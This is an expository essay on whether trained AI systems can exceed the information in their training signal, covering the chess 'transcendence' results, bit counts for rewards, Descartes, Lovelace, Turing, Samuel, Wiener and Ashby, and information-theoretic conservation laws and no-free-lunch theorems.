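# Whether a trained system's capabilities can exceed the information in its training signal, and how such gains are measured

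## What does it mean for a trained system to exceed its training signal?

In machine learning, engineers run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system in response to examples, scores and corrections, rather than writing its instructions by hand. The training signal is everything that tells the system how to change: the data, the labels that people or programs attach to them, the rewards, and the results of any checks on the output. A capability is what the trained system can do on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions of use. Whether a capability can exceed the training signal depends on what "exceed" means and on whether the signal is, as it seems, all the system had to learn from.

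Chess offers a small, well-measured example. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to continue written records of games from the website Lichess. The network received the moves and result of each game, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. A version trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500 when set to nearly always play the move it gave the highest probability. A version trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain over its players.

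The first model reached a rating near 1500, although nobody in its training games was rated near that level. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to different players making different mistakes, which cancel out when the model plays the most common move. On this account, the other players' moves compensated for each player's mistakes, so although the model outperformed every person in its data, it may have used only what the data as a whole contained.

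### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The chess model has 50 million of them, and large language models have billions. Training also needs a loss, a formula that gives the network's output on an example a single number, which is higher for worse outputs. The training program works out whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and goes on to the next examples.

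Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model takes in the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is small if the actual next token had a high probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answers are already in the text. This stage, called pre-training, uses an enormous collection of text and produces a base model.

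The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training that usually follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. If another model (the teacher) wrote those examples, the procedure is called distillation, and the model being trained is the student. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

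Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are mathematically similar. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the update for an attempt is the next-token prediction update on that attempt's text, multiplied by the reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model in effect imitates its own right answers. The rewards can come from people's preferences or from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, a unit test for a program or the rules of a game. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the learner in this setting receives only a score for the action it took, not the correct action.

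### Bits and entropy

Comparing what went into a system with what came out requires a unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, provided one, the bit, and credited the word to the statistician J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as how a fair coin landed. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so that rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average over all the possible outcomes:

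H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, heads carries 0.51 bits and tails 1.74, and the average weighted by probability is 0.88. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero, since an observer learns nothing from the toss.

The loss in next-token prediction is the same quantity. For each token, it is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering the loss therefore reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text using the network's predictions.

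Shannon was measuring the load on telephone and telegraph lines, and he set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". As a result, his measure gives odd results when applied to learning. A page of random letters and spaces carries about 4.75 bits per character, while English prose carries around one because so much of it is predictable. The random page so has several times more information than a page of a geometry textbook, though nobody could learn anything from it, and a second copy of the textbook page adds no information to the first.

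### The routes into a trained system

Information or structure can enter a trained system in at least eight ways.

| Route | What enters by it |
|---|---|
| Data | Texts, images or game records that the system learns to continue or reproduce |
| Labels | Answers that people or other models attach to the data |
| Rewards | Scores for the system's own attempts |
| Architecture and learning algorithm | A leaning towards some kinds of rule over others |
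| Computation | Consequences worked out from what is already there |
| Random numbers | Starting weights, the order of examples, variety among attempts |
| Environment or verifier | Facts about a game, a program or a proof, through its response to what the system does |
| Developers' choices | Knowledge of test results, through the runs they keep and the runs they drop |

The training signal, as defined above, includes data, labels, rewards and verifiers' verdicts. A system's capabilities may also depend partly on its architecture, computation, random numbers and the choice of runs, which are not part of the signal.

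The routes differ widely in how much information they can carry. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. The attempt may run to hundreds of words, but the model wrote them, and without the reward they contain nothing that would help it improve. One experiment in the paper used 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A single written solution of a thousand characters carries about a thousand bits, though many of them encode wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

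No finite set of examples determines what to do in a new case, so the learner's architecture and algorithm must favour one continuation over another. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a preference, for simple rules, to explain how a model can combine facts that no single source had put together.

Random numbers contain no information about the task, but they make the attempts vary. A verifier can pick out a good attempt only if one of them happens to be good.

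Computation is the hardest route to classify. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both can be described briefly, yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. Processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something outside it, according to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The paper accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, which it attributes to a definition of information that assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

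The developers' choice of runs is easy to overlook because it happens outside the training program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate training and testing until the results satisfy them. Each round lets some information about the tests into the system, even if no run trained on a test question. The amount can be small, because keeping the best of N runs passes on at most log₂ N bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates (the size of each update's step) for every version of their model and kept the best, which passes on at most 2.8 bits per version, though all of that information bears on the score.

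A gain over one route may thus come from another, and general statements about limits on learning often do not specify the route. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that in supervised learning a system can never learn more than the examples provide, so the teacher is an upper limit for the pupil, while in reinforcement learning there is no teacher to hold the system back, "only the world to explore". The claim about examples may well hold for all of them taken together. But it does not follow that a teacher is an upper limit when there are many teachers, and the chess model, which learned by imitation alone, outplayed every one of its own. In reinforcement learning, the world that the system explores is itself a route, and often provides a lot of information.

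### Four things "exceed" can mean

People who say a system has exceeded its training signal may mean that it scores higher than its best source, where a source is a person, program or model whose behaviour supplied the data or labels. They may instead mean that its weights hold more bits than the signal supplied, that it does things that never appeared in the data, or that it produces results no person had obtained before. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

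The chess model scores higher than its best source. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that this gain comes from removing errors, and that it is not evidence that the model can devise solutions a human expert could not. A model can outscore its sources using only information in the data. In a simulation by Abreu and colleagues, a hundred artificial experts each gave correct answers for about 20% of a set of invented facts and random wrong answers for the rest. A model trained on their writings got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. About twenty experts had any given fact right, while the others' errors were scattered, so the correct answer appeared in the data many times.

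The number of bits in a network does not measure what it can do. A network filled with random numbers holds a great many bits that no training signal supplied, yet it can do nothing. Morris and colleagues froze a language model of about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, although the update could hold at most 208 bits, far fewer than the verdicts could have supplied. Twenty-six bytes are surely too few to spell out how to solve word problems, so most of the skill must have been in the frozen weights already. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have met similar problems in pre-training. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives 88.2% for the untrained model, a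 figure taken from earlier work, and 91.8% for the trained one.

For large language models, the claim about bits is usually false, because the training text contains more information than the weights can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can improve only by memorizing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8. Even at the higher rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold some 29 billion bits, and a model of that size has been trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each token carried only one bit, the text would still contain about 500 times more information than the weights could store.

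AlphaZero plays superhuman chess however the information in its network is measured, but the choice of measure determines whether the network holds much more information than went into training it. Measured by file size, the network is large and holds much more than went in. Its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is small and hardly exceeds what went in, because a program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the starting value of the random-number generator could in principle reproduce the network.

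A system can correctly do something never shown in its training data without surpassing its sources or producing new knowledge. For example, a language model can add two numbers correctly even if that particular sum never appeared in its training text. Abreu and colleagues set a harder test. They gave each artificial expert its own cluster of facts, then asked the model questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. None of these questions had appeared in training, and no expert could have answered them. The model got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. How new this ability is depends on how finely one describes the task. The combinations were absent from the data, but the data contained every fact in them and plenty of other two-step questions from which the model could learn the pattern.

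It is also easy to produce a result that no person had, if the phrase is taken literally. The product of two randomly chosen forty-digit numbers has almost certainly never been written down, and a small program can compute it. People usually mean a result that experts wanted and could not get, but even that does not require a system better than its sources. Suppose a model solves fewer problems than the mathematicians whose papers it learned from, but makes a million attempts at an open problem, and a proof checker accepts one of them. The proof is new to everyone, although the model is still the weaker mathematician on average. Random variation among the attempts, a great deal of computation and the checker made the result possible. The theory of imitation so far explains little about such cases. Abreu and colleagues call what is missing "skill discovery" and leave it outside their framework.

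## Where does the principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause come from, and how was it applied to machines?

The belief that a machine can do no more than its makers put into it is a special case of the older doctrine that nothing can be greater than its cause. The French philosopher René Descartes gave the best-known statement of it in his *Meditations* (1641), where he used it to argue that God exists.

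### Descartes's principle

In the Third Meditation, Descartes writes that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He argues that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and a cause cannot give what it does not have, so any surplus in the effect would have come from nothing. Philosophers now call this requirement the causal adequacy principle.

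The maxim "nothing comes from nothing" goes back at least to the Roman poet Lucretius, and principles like Descartes's appear in Plato, Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. The maxim is weaker than Descartes's principle, because one can hold that everything has a cause without holding that the cause must equal its effect. To derive the principle from the maxim, Descartes has to treat reality as something that passes from cause to effect, as money passes from one purse to another.

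Descartes used "reality" to mean how independently a thing exists, not whether it exists. A mode, such as the shape of a stone or a passing thought, has the least reality because it depends on the thing that has it. A finite substance, such as a stone or a mind, has more because it depends only on God. God, the infinite substance, has the most because he depends on nothing.

A cause can contain what it gives in two ways. It contains a quality "formally" if it literally has that quality, as a fire that heats a pan is itself hot, and "eminently" if it has the quality in some higher form. Someone with a thousand pounds in cash has the money formally, while someone who owns a house has it eminently, because they could sell the house for it. Descartes needed the second way because he believed that God made stones but is not made of stone.

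Descartes applied the principle to ideas in his argument for God. As a state of mind, every idea is a mode and has the same low degree of reality. But ideas also represent things, and Descartes held that an idea's cause must have as much reality as the thing the idea represents would have. His idea of God represents an infinite substance, and since he is finite, he concluded that the idea must have come from God. He compared this to a man who has the design of a very intricate machine in his head. The man must have seen such a machine, heard about one or been clever enough to invent it.

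Thomas Hobbes, in the objections published with the *Meditations*, asked whether one thing can be more real than another. Descartes answered that a substance is more of a thing than a mode, and an infinite substance more than a finite one. He called this self-evident, which gives anyone who shares Hobbes's doubt little reason to accept it. His scale also has very few levels. A chess machine and its builder are both finite, so nothing in the ranking prevents the machine from playing better than its builder. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to machines has to replace "reality" with another quantity, such as skill, design or information, and then show that this quantity cannot grow.

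The Second Objections, which the friar Marin Mersenne collected, offered a counterexample. Flies, other animals and plants seemed to arise from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, so the effect had something its causes lacked. Descartes replied that either animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or they do, and then sun, rain and earth are not their complete cause. Both sides had the biology wrong, but the second answer matters for what came later because it protects the principle from any counterexample. A defender can always suppose that some further cause contributed. But the principle then no longer implies anything about a particular cause we have identified.

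Descartes also wrote about the limits of machines, but his reasons had little to do with this principle. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) examines a passage of the *Discourse* (1637) where Descartes imagines a machine that talks. He allows that such a machine might do some things as well as people or even better. He thought it would fail at others because each kind of action needs its own mechanism, whereas reason is a "universal instrument". Still, he called a machine that could match people at everything impossible only "for all practical purposes". In Wheeler's reading, Descartes also thought bodily machines could change with use, because the fluid he believed flowed through the nerves reshapes the brain as it passes, so later responses depend partly on earlier encounters.

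### Darwin and the ignorant maker

The principle was most widely used in the argument from design, which held that since a clock needs a clockmaker, a living body, being more intricate than any clock, must have had a maker of still greater intelligence. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) described another way such a body could arise. Offspring vary, but not because the variations are needed, and those variations that help an animal survive and breed become more common. Over many generations, this process builds complicated organs that nobody planned.

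In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a hostile reader of Darwin, complained that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman. He thought the theory amounted to the claim that a maker can produce a flawless machine with no idea how to build one. He called this a strange inversion of reasoning and plainly expected readers to find it absurd.

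The philosopher Dennett (2009) accepted the description but not the complaint. He contrasted a "trickle-down" theory, in which lesser things come from greater ones, with Darwin's "bubble-up" theory. He saw the same inversion in Alan Turing's work on computing, where a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In an interview with Big Think, he called the common lesson "competence without comprehension" and argued that comprehension is built from many lesser competences. Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, still described the two inversions as siblings.

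Beverley was right that no part of the process needs to understand the result. His word "ignorance" fits the variations, which arise without regard to what would be useful, but it fits the environment less well. A cold winter kills thinly furred animals more often than thickly furred ones, and this difference in survival passes information about the climate to the next generation. Natural selection refutes the claim that a well-designed thing needs a designer at least as accomplished as itself. A defender of Descartes could still reply, as Descartes did about the flies, that the complete cause includes every environment in which the animal's ancestors lived.

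### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The view still has defenders. An essay in The American Scholar uses her phrase as a heading and argues that a computer cannot think and instead preserves people's thoughts in a form a machine can execute.

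Turing answered Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He doubted that people are original by her standard either, since their work may have grown from seeds planted by teachers. To the weaker claim that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it also knows all the consequences of that fact.

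Turing separates two claims that Lovelace's phrase combines, that we put a result into the machine and that we knew the result. A programmer may know how to order each step without knowing where the steps lead, and so may be surprised by the result. That surprise shows that the two claims are different, but on its own it is weak evidence of originality, because a person who calculates slowly will be surprised by the result of a multiplication.

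In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts (checkers) program that looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces each side had. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not the correct weights or whether a given feature was good or bad. The program adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself and comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

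Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the assumption that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) cited draughts programs that could beat their programmers. He thought these programs showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave to different features. He was mainly worried about control, because a machine might act so fast that people understood what it was doing only after they could no longer stop it.

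Samuel disagreed with Wiener, although his own program was among the best examples supporting Wiener's view. In the central passage of his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Years later, in comments on Wiener's papers, Samuel still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation", though he called an earlier paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, "a level-headed assessment".

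The two men hardly disagreed about what the program did. Samuel put in a procedure, and the weights followed from it. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, then a computer never produces anything new, but neither does a mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms. If it covers only what the programmer knew or could have worked out, then Samuel's own results show that a computer can produce something new. He had a stronger case when he denied that the machine had a will of its own, but that is a separate question from whether it can play better than he could.

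Samuel's choices did set limits. Wiener noted that the draughts programs played the endgame clumsily because most of them used one strategy throughout. Adjusting the weights could not fix this. When few pieces are left, moving into position matters more than attacking, so the programs needed a separate set of weights for that stage, which nobody had provided.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, had posed this question several years earlier in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952). When he presented the problem that March at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics in New York, he did not count winning by calculating more as outplaying the designer. If the designer can look three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead. It has to win by better judgement, which the designer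 cannot supply because he does not have it.

In Ashby's method, a random source independent of the designer proposes ways of playing. The machine tries them in games, keeps those that lead to wins and changes those that lead to losses. The designer has to know what counts as winning, but not how to win.

Ashby had already built a device that worked this way, though it did not play chess. The Homeostat was four connected boxes, each with a needle. When the needles were not stable at their central positions, the device replaced its settings with values from a table of random numbers, and it stopped once all four needles were stable. A bystander could set the connections however he liked, and the Homeostat would search again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings without working out which of them would restore stability in any given case. Selecting one combination from 300,000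 takes about 18 bits of information.

At the Macy conference Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that the random source adds no information. A player could not learn which opening is sound from any number of random moves.

Bigelow was right about the noise, and Ashby did not strictly need it, because a machine that tried the 300,000 settings in numerical order would also find a stable one. The recipe needs a supply of candidates that includes some better than the designer's own, and a way to find them. The information about chess comes from the results of games. A result of win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so a thousand games can supply at most about 1,600 bits about which ways of playing work. They will usually supply much less, because opponents are inconsistent and many results are predictable. A loss also does not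 identify the move that caused it. The index to Ashby's journal at ashby.info has an entry on the danger that eliminating wrong moves "may eliminate too much".

Ashby also tried to measure how much of a machine's design comes from its designer. One journal summary at ashby.info gives the total design of a machine with n possible states as n log n bits, because each state can lead to any of n next states, which makes nⁿ possible machines. A machine with 64 states therefore takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits to specify. If the designer fixes 84 of those bits and experience fixes the rest, the designer seems responsible for about a fifth of the design. Ashby added that such a fraction has a meaning only if no variety is lost along the way. If several different choices by the designer would have led to the same finished machine, some of his decisions made no difference, and the shares no longer add up.

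### Amplifying selection

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby turned the chess argument into a general method. He started by claiming that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possibilities. Producing possibilities is easy. By his estimate, the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code of lefts and rights, spell out the identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out every false variant of it, and a mathematician differs from the air in rejecting those variants.

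He then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He suggested that medieval engineers must have reasoned similarly that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Today a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. This doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because the work happens in two stages, with his muscles lifting the coal and the burning coal turning the wheels. A designer can likewise use a little selection to set going something that selects far more. For example, a gardener chooses only the sieve, which then separates all the stones from the soil.

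Ashby quantified this with the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby counted this as amplification because one bit had determined 15.6.

The example also shows the limits of the idea. The other bits came from the telephone directory, which somebody had compiled, rather than from the man's decision, just as the factory's power came from the coal. Ashby's amplifier thus needs a store of selection outside the designer. For a chess machine, the store is in the rules and in its opponents' play. In the preface to the reprint, the editor similarly concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its builder and the environment that sends it information, taken together.

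The designer contributes the test, which can be much simpler than anything that passes it. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. These conditions are quick to list, but finding a stable arrangement that meets them may be beyond anyone's ability. Because the machine would select only for those conditions, it might select a society that met all three but was intolerable in other ways. Wiener warned that a machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

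A test is also useful only if the search can finish in the time available. If one candidate in a million passes, each rejection provides only about 0.0000014 bits, and the search has to go through a great many rejections. Ashby's identity has 13 symbols, each of which could be any of about 50 signs, giving 50¹³ possible strings. A machine that tried a million strings a second would take nearly 400 million years to try them all. If it could test each symbol separately, it would need at most 13 × 50 = 650 trials. Ashby put his hopes in problems that can be divided this way, and in using models and earlier knowledge to narrow the search.

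Finding the identity in 650 trials requires a test that marks each symbol right or wrong, and whoever builds that test must already have the identity written down. The search can therefore only return what the builder knew. Testing whole strings is slower, but it requires only a way to check whether an equation is true, so it can find one the builder has never seen.

Part of Descartes's principle holds for such machines if we read "reality" as information and "cause" as the complete cause. The rules, the test, the candidates, the computation and the responses of the world together account for everything the machine can do. The designer is only part of this cause and does not need to have the machine's skill. Someone who knows what checkmate is, but not how to achieve it, can still write the test that selects for it.

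## What do the conservation laws of information theory forbid?

If "reality" in Descartes's principle means information, mathematicians can prove a version of the principle. They need a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and Shannon's theory provides one. The mutual information between W and X is the average fall in an observer's uncertainty about W on learning X:

I(W;X) = H(W) − H(W|X)

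Here H(W) is the entropy of W, and H(W|X) is the average entropy of W that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero if W and X are independent and equals H(W) if X determines W.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose W is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and X is a report that is right 90% of the time. Before reading the report, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about W. Afterwards, one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The report therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about W.

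Now suppose someone translates, summarises or otherwise processes the report into a new message Y, without any other access to W. The three form a Markov chain, W → X → Y, which means that Y gives no further clue about W to anyone who already knows X. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

The reason is that the total information X and Y carry about W can be calculated in two ways. It equals I(W;X) plus whatever Y adds once X is known, which is zero by assumption. It also equals I(W;Y) plus whatever X adds once Y is known, which cannot be negative. So I(W;Y) cannot exceed I(W;X). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a more intuitive explanation. Processing may rename the possible messages, which changes nothing, or merge some of them, which can only lose distinctions.

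More reports add information if their errors are independent. Three reports that are each right 90% of the time together carry about 0.86 bits. This is less than three times the 0.53 bits in one report, because the reports partly repeat each other and W contains only one bit. Their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time but carries only 0.82 bits, because it omits whether the reports agreed. A unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time, and a split one only 90%. Three copies of one report still carry 0.53 bits, and their majority is right 90% of the time.

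Alemi and Fischer (2018), in *THERML*, apply the inequality to training. Some process in the world produces the data, and the training program turns the data into parameters. If the parameters depend on the process only through the data, they cannot hold more information about it than the data do. Alemi and Fischer add that only a tiny share of the information in a large dataset concerns the process. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a million tosses carry about 720,000 bits on average. Only about nine of those bits concern the chance of heads, and the rest record how each toss happened to land.

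### The law for a single file

Mutual information is an average over all possible outcomes, so a particular message can still leave an observer less certain than before. For example, a family that is almost sure its house is not on fire may become less sure when an unreliable smoke alarm goes off. Averages are also awkward for measuring the information in a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi relate that Andrei Kolmogorov thought Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to a novel.

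The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, a definition that doesn't use probabilities. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can compute the digits of π and telling it to stop after one million takes only about 30 more bits. But at most about one in a thousand strings of any given length can be produced by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, since a program in one language can translate programs written in another. No program can compute K for every string, so in practice researchers can only find an upper limit on a string's complexity by compressing it.

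Processing a file with a program f can increase its complexity only by about the length of f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

This is because a program can output f(x) by running the shortest program for x and passing the result to f. The constant c covers the instructions that join these two steps and does not depend on x.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found the counterpart of the data-processing inequality. The information that two files share is I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Levin's law limits how much processing x can add to what it shares with y:

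I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f) + c

The term K(f) is necessary because the program might contain information about y. In the extreme case, f ignores its input and prints y. Levin published such inequalities in 1974 without proofs. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) contains the first published proof of the version for infinite sequences and random processing.

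Randomness changes this only slightly. A short program that tosses coins can output a file much more complex than itself, because a long run of tosses almost certainly has no short description. But the output is very unlikely to contain much information about any particular file y that the input did not already contain. The probability of gaining d bits about y falls roughly as 2⁻ᵈ, so the chance of gaining 20 bits is around one in a million, up to a constant factor.

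Levin used this result to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list axioms that settle every statement of arithmetic without contradiction. In *Forbidden Information*, he shows that any such completion of arithmetic would contain information that no mixture of computation and chance has a real prospect of producing. This extends the limit to random guessing, even though coin tosses can produce some things that no deterministic program can.

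The conservation laws are theorems about computations, and applying them to the world requires a further assumption. Levin supports that assumption in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), the online edition of a 1984 paper, by noting that we can usually explain physical processes as combinations of computation and chance. He calls the assumption a postulate and accepts that nobody can prove it.

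### Programs that write their own training data

A program of 10,000 bits could write a billion sentences, train a model on them, have the model write a billion more, and repeat this a million times. If no step uses random numbers, the final model has a low Kolmogorov complexity, as AlphaZero's network does. The final model's complexity is at most about 10,000 bits, plus some 30 bits for the number of rounds.

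Real language models use random numbers when they write, so their output can have a much higher complexity. By Levin's law, however, the extra bits are almost certainly noise with respect to any outside fact. If nothing in the program or its inputs bears on the height of a mountain, the model may write the right height by chance, but it can't distinguish that number from the wrong ones it also writes.

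*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training loop "information-closed" if the model learns from its own samples and receives no other signal about the task. Each round of such a loop can preserve or lose information about the task but cannot add any. A loop is "information-open" if something outside the model, such as a verifier or a fixed teacher, supplies information the model lacks.

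Whether a verifier supplies new information depends on how information is measured. A thermometer supplies facts that no program could compute from the model and its data. A proof checker's verdicts, however, follow from its code and the proofs submitted to it. By Kolmogorov's measure, a million verdicts therefore add no more information than the checker's code contains, and that code may be only a few thousand lines long. But each verdict may still be new information to a model that cannot tell which of its proofs are valid. The same applies to the rules of chess in self-play.

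### What the theorems leave open

Neither law limits the score a system can get on a task. A report that is wrong 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about the answer, as much as one that is right 90% of the time. Reversing every verdict raises the score from 10% to 90% without adding any information about W.

The inequality does limit how far such improvement can go. With a single report that is right 90% of the time, no processing can give a yes-or-no answer that is right more often. But a system may perform well below the limit set by its inputs. "No new information about W" implies "no new capability" only if the system already makes full use of the information it has. Trained systems rarely do, and much of training consists of getting closer to that limit.

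For many skills, the inputs determine the right answer, so information theory allows perfect performance. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so it contains all the information about them, even if finding them would take longer than a lifetime. The rules of chess likewise determine the best moves in every position. A program that has the rules could play perfectly without violating the data-processing inequality, so the inequality cannot explain why a program plays badly or rule out improvement.

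The laws also do not limit how quickly a learner can gain information. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with an object hidden in one of many places. If the places are 1,024 boxes, a full record of their contents carries 10 bits about where the object is. A learner who has time to open only half of them gets 5.5 bits on average. With more time, the learner gets more information from the same record. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the laws set a ceiling for all methods but do not show which method will get closest to it. Measures of information for learners with limited computation are meant to address this.

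The inequality also applies only if all the information about W in Y comes through X, as the chain W → X → Y assumes. The developers' choice of runs, or facts the model looks up while answering, can bring in information about W by other routes, and X must then include those routes too.

### No free lunch

A learner also needs some basis for going beyond its examples. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to show that no basis is better than any other. Suppose each of eight objects has a label, yes or no, and a learner sees five of the labels. The other three could be any of 2³ = 8 combinations. If all eight are equally likely, any guess about an unseen label is right in four of them, so every learner averages 50% on the unseen labels.

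This applies even to standard ways of choosing between hypotheses, such as cross-validation, where scientists test hypotheses on data they had set aside and keep the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that without an assumption about which problems are likely, the theorems give no reason to prefer cross-validation to another fixed way of choosing. He also gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well its biases match the probabilities of the possible problems.

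The usual reply is that real-world labels are not drawn at random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) formalize this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They prove that a model of limited size cannot do noticeably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels, because a model that predicts labels well also provides a short way to write them down, and almost all random labellings are incompressible. Averaging over all possible problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over problems that nobody could learn.

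Real data have much more pattern. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets to well below their original size. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well, even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of photographs. Language models also favoured simpler sequences. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities as the formulas needed to produce them grew longer. Even a smaller, untrained model with random weights produced simple repeating patterns more often than chance.

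The evidence is strong enough to reject the uniform average as a description of the problems learners face, even though the tests with random weights used very simple sequences and people tend to collect datasets where they already expect a pattern. It does not prove that simple rules will keep working, a question Goldblum and colleagues connect to Hume's problem of justifying any inference from past to future.

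In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald accept that a procedure using only data must have some bias. But they argue that many standard algorithms also take as input a model, which is a set of assumptions the user chooses for the problem. We can then justify the algorithm by showing that it does as well as possible relative to that model, without claiming that it would do well everywhere.

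### Must a successful search have been given its information?

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), William Dembski and Robert Marks developed a related argument about searches. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and a better one with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the better search's "active information". For example, suppose a path has 1,048,576 marked points and rises to a single summit before falling again. Reading the height at 40 random points gives about a 1 in 26,000 chance of landing on the summit. A better method compares two neighbouring points in the middle to find which half contains the summit, then repeats the process in that half. After 20 comparisons, or 40 readings, it is certain to have found the summit, so its active information is log₂ 26,000, or about 14.7 bits.

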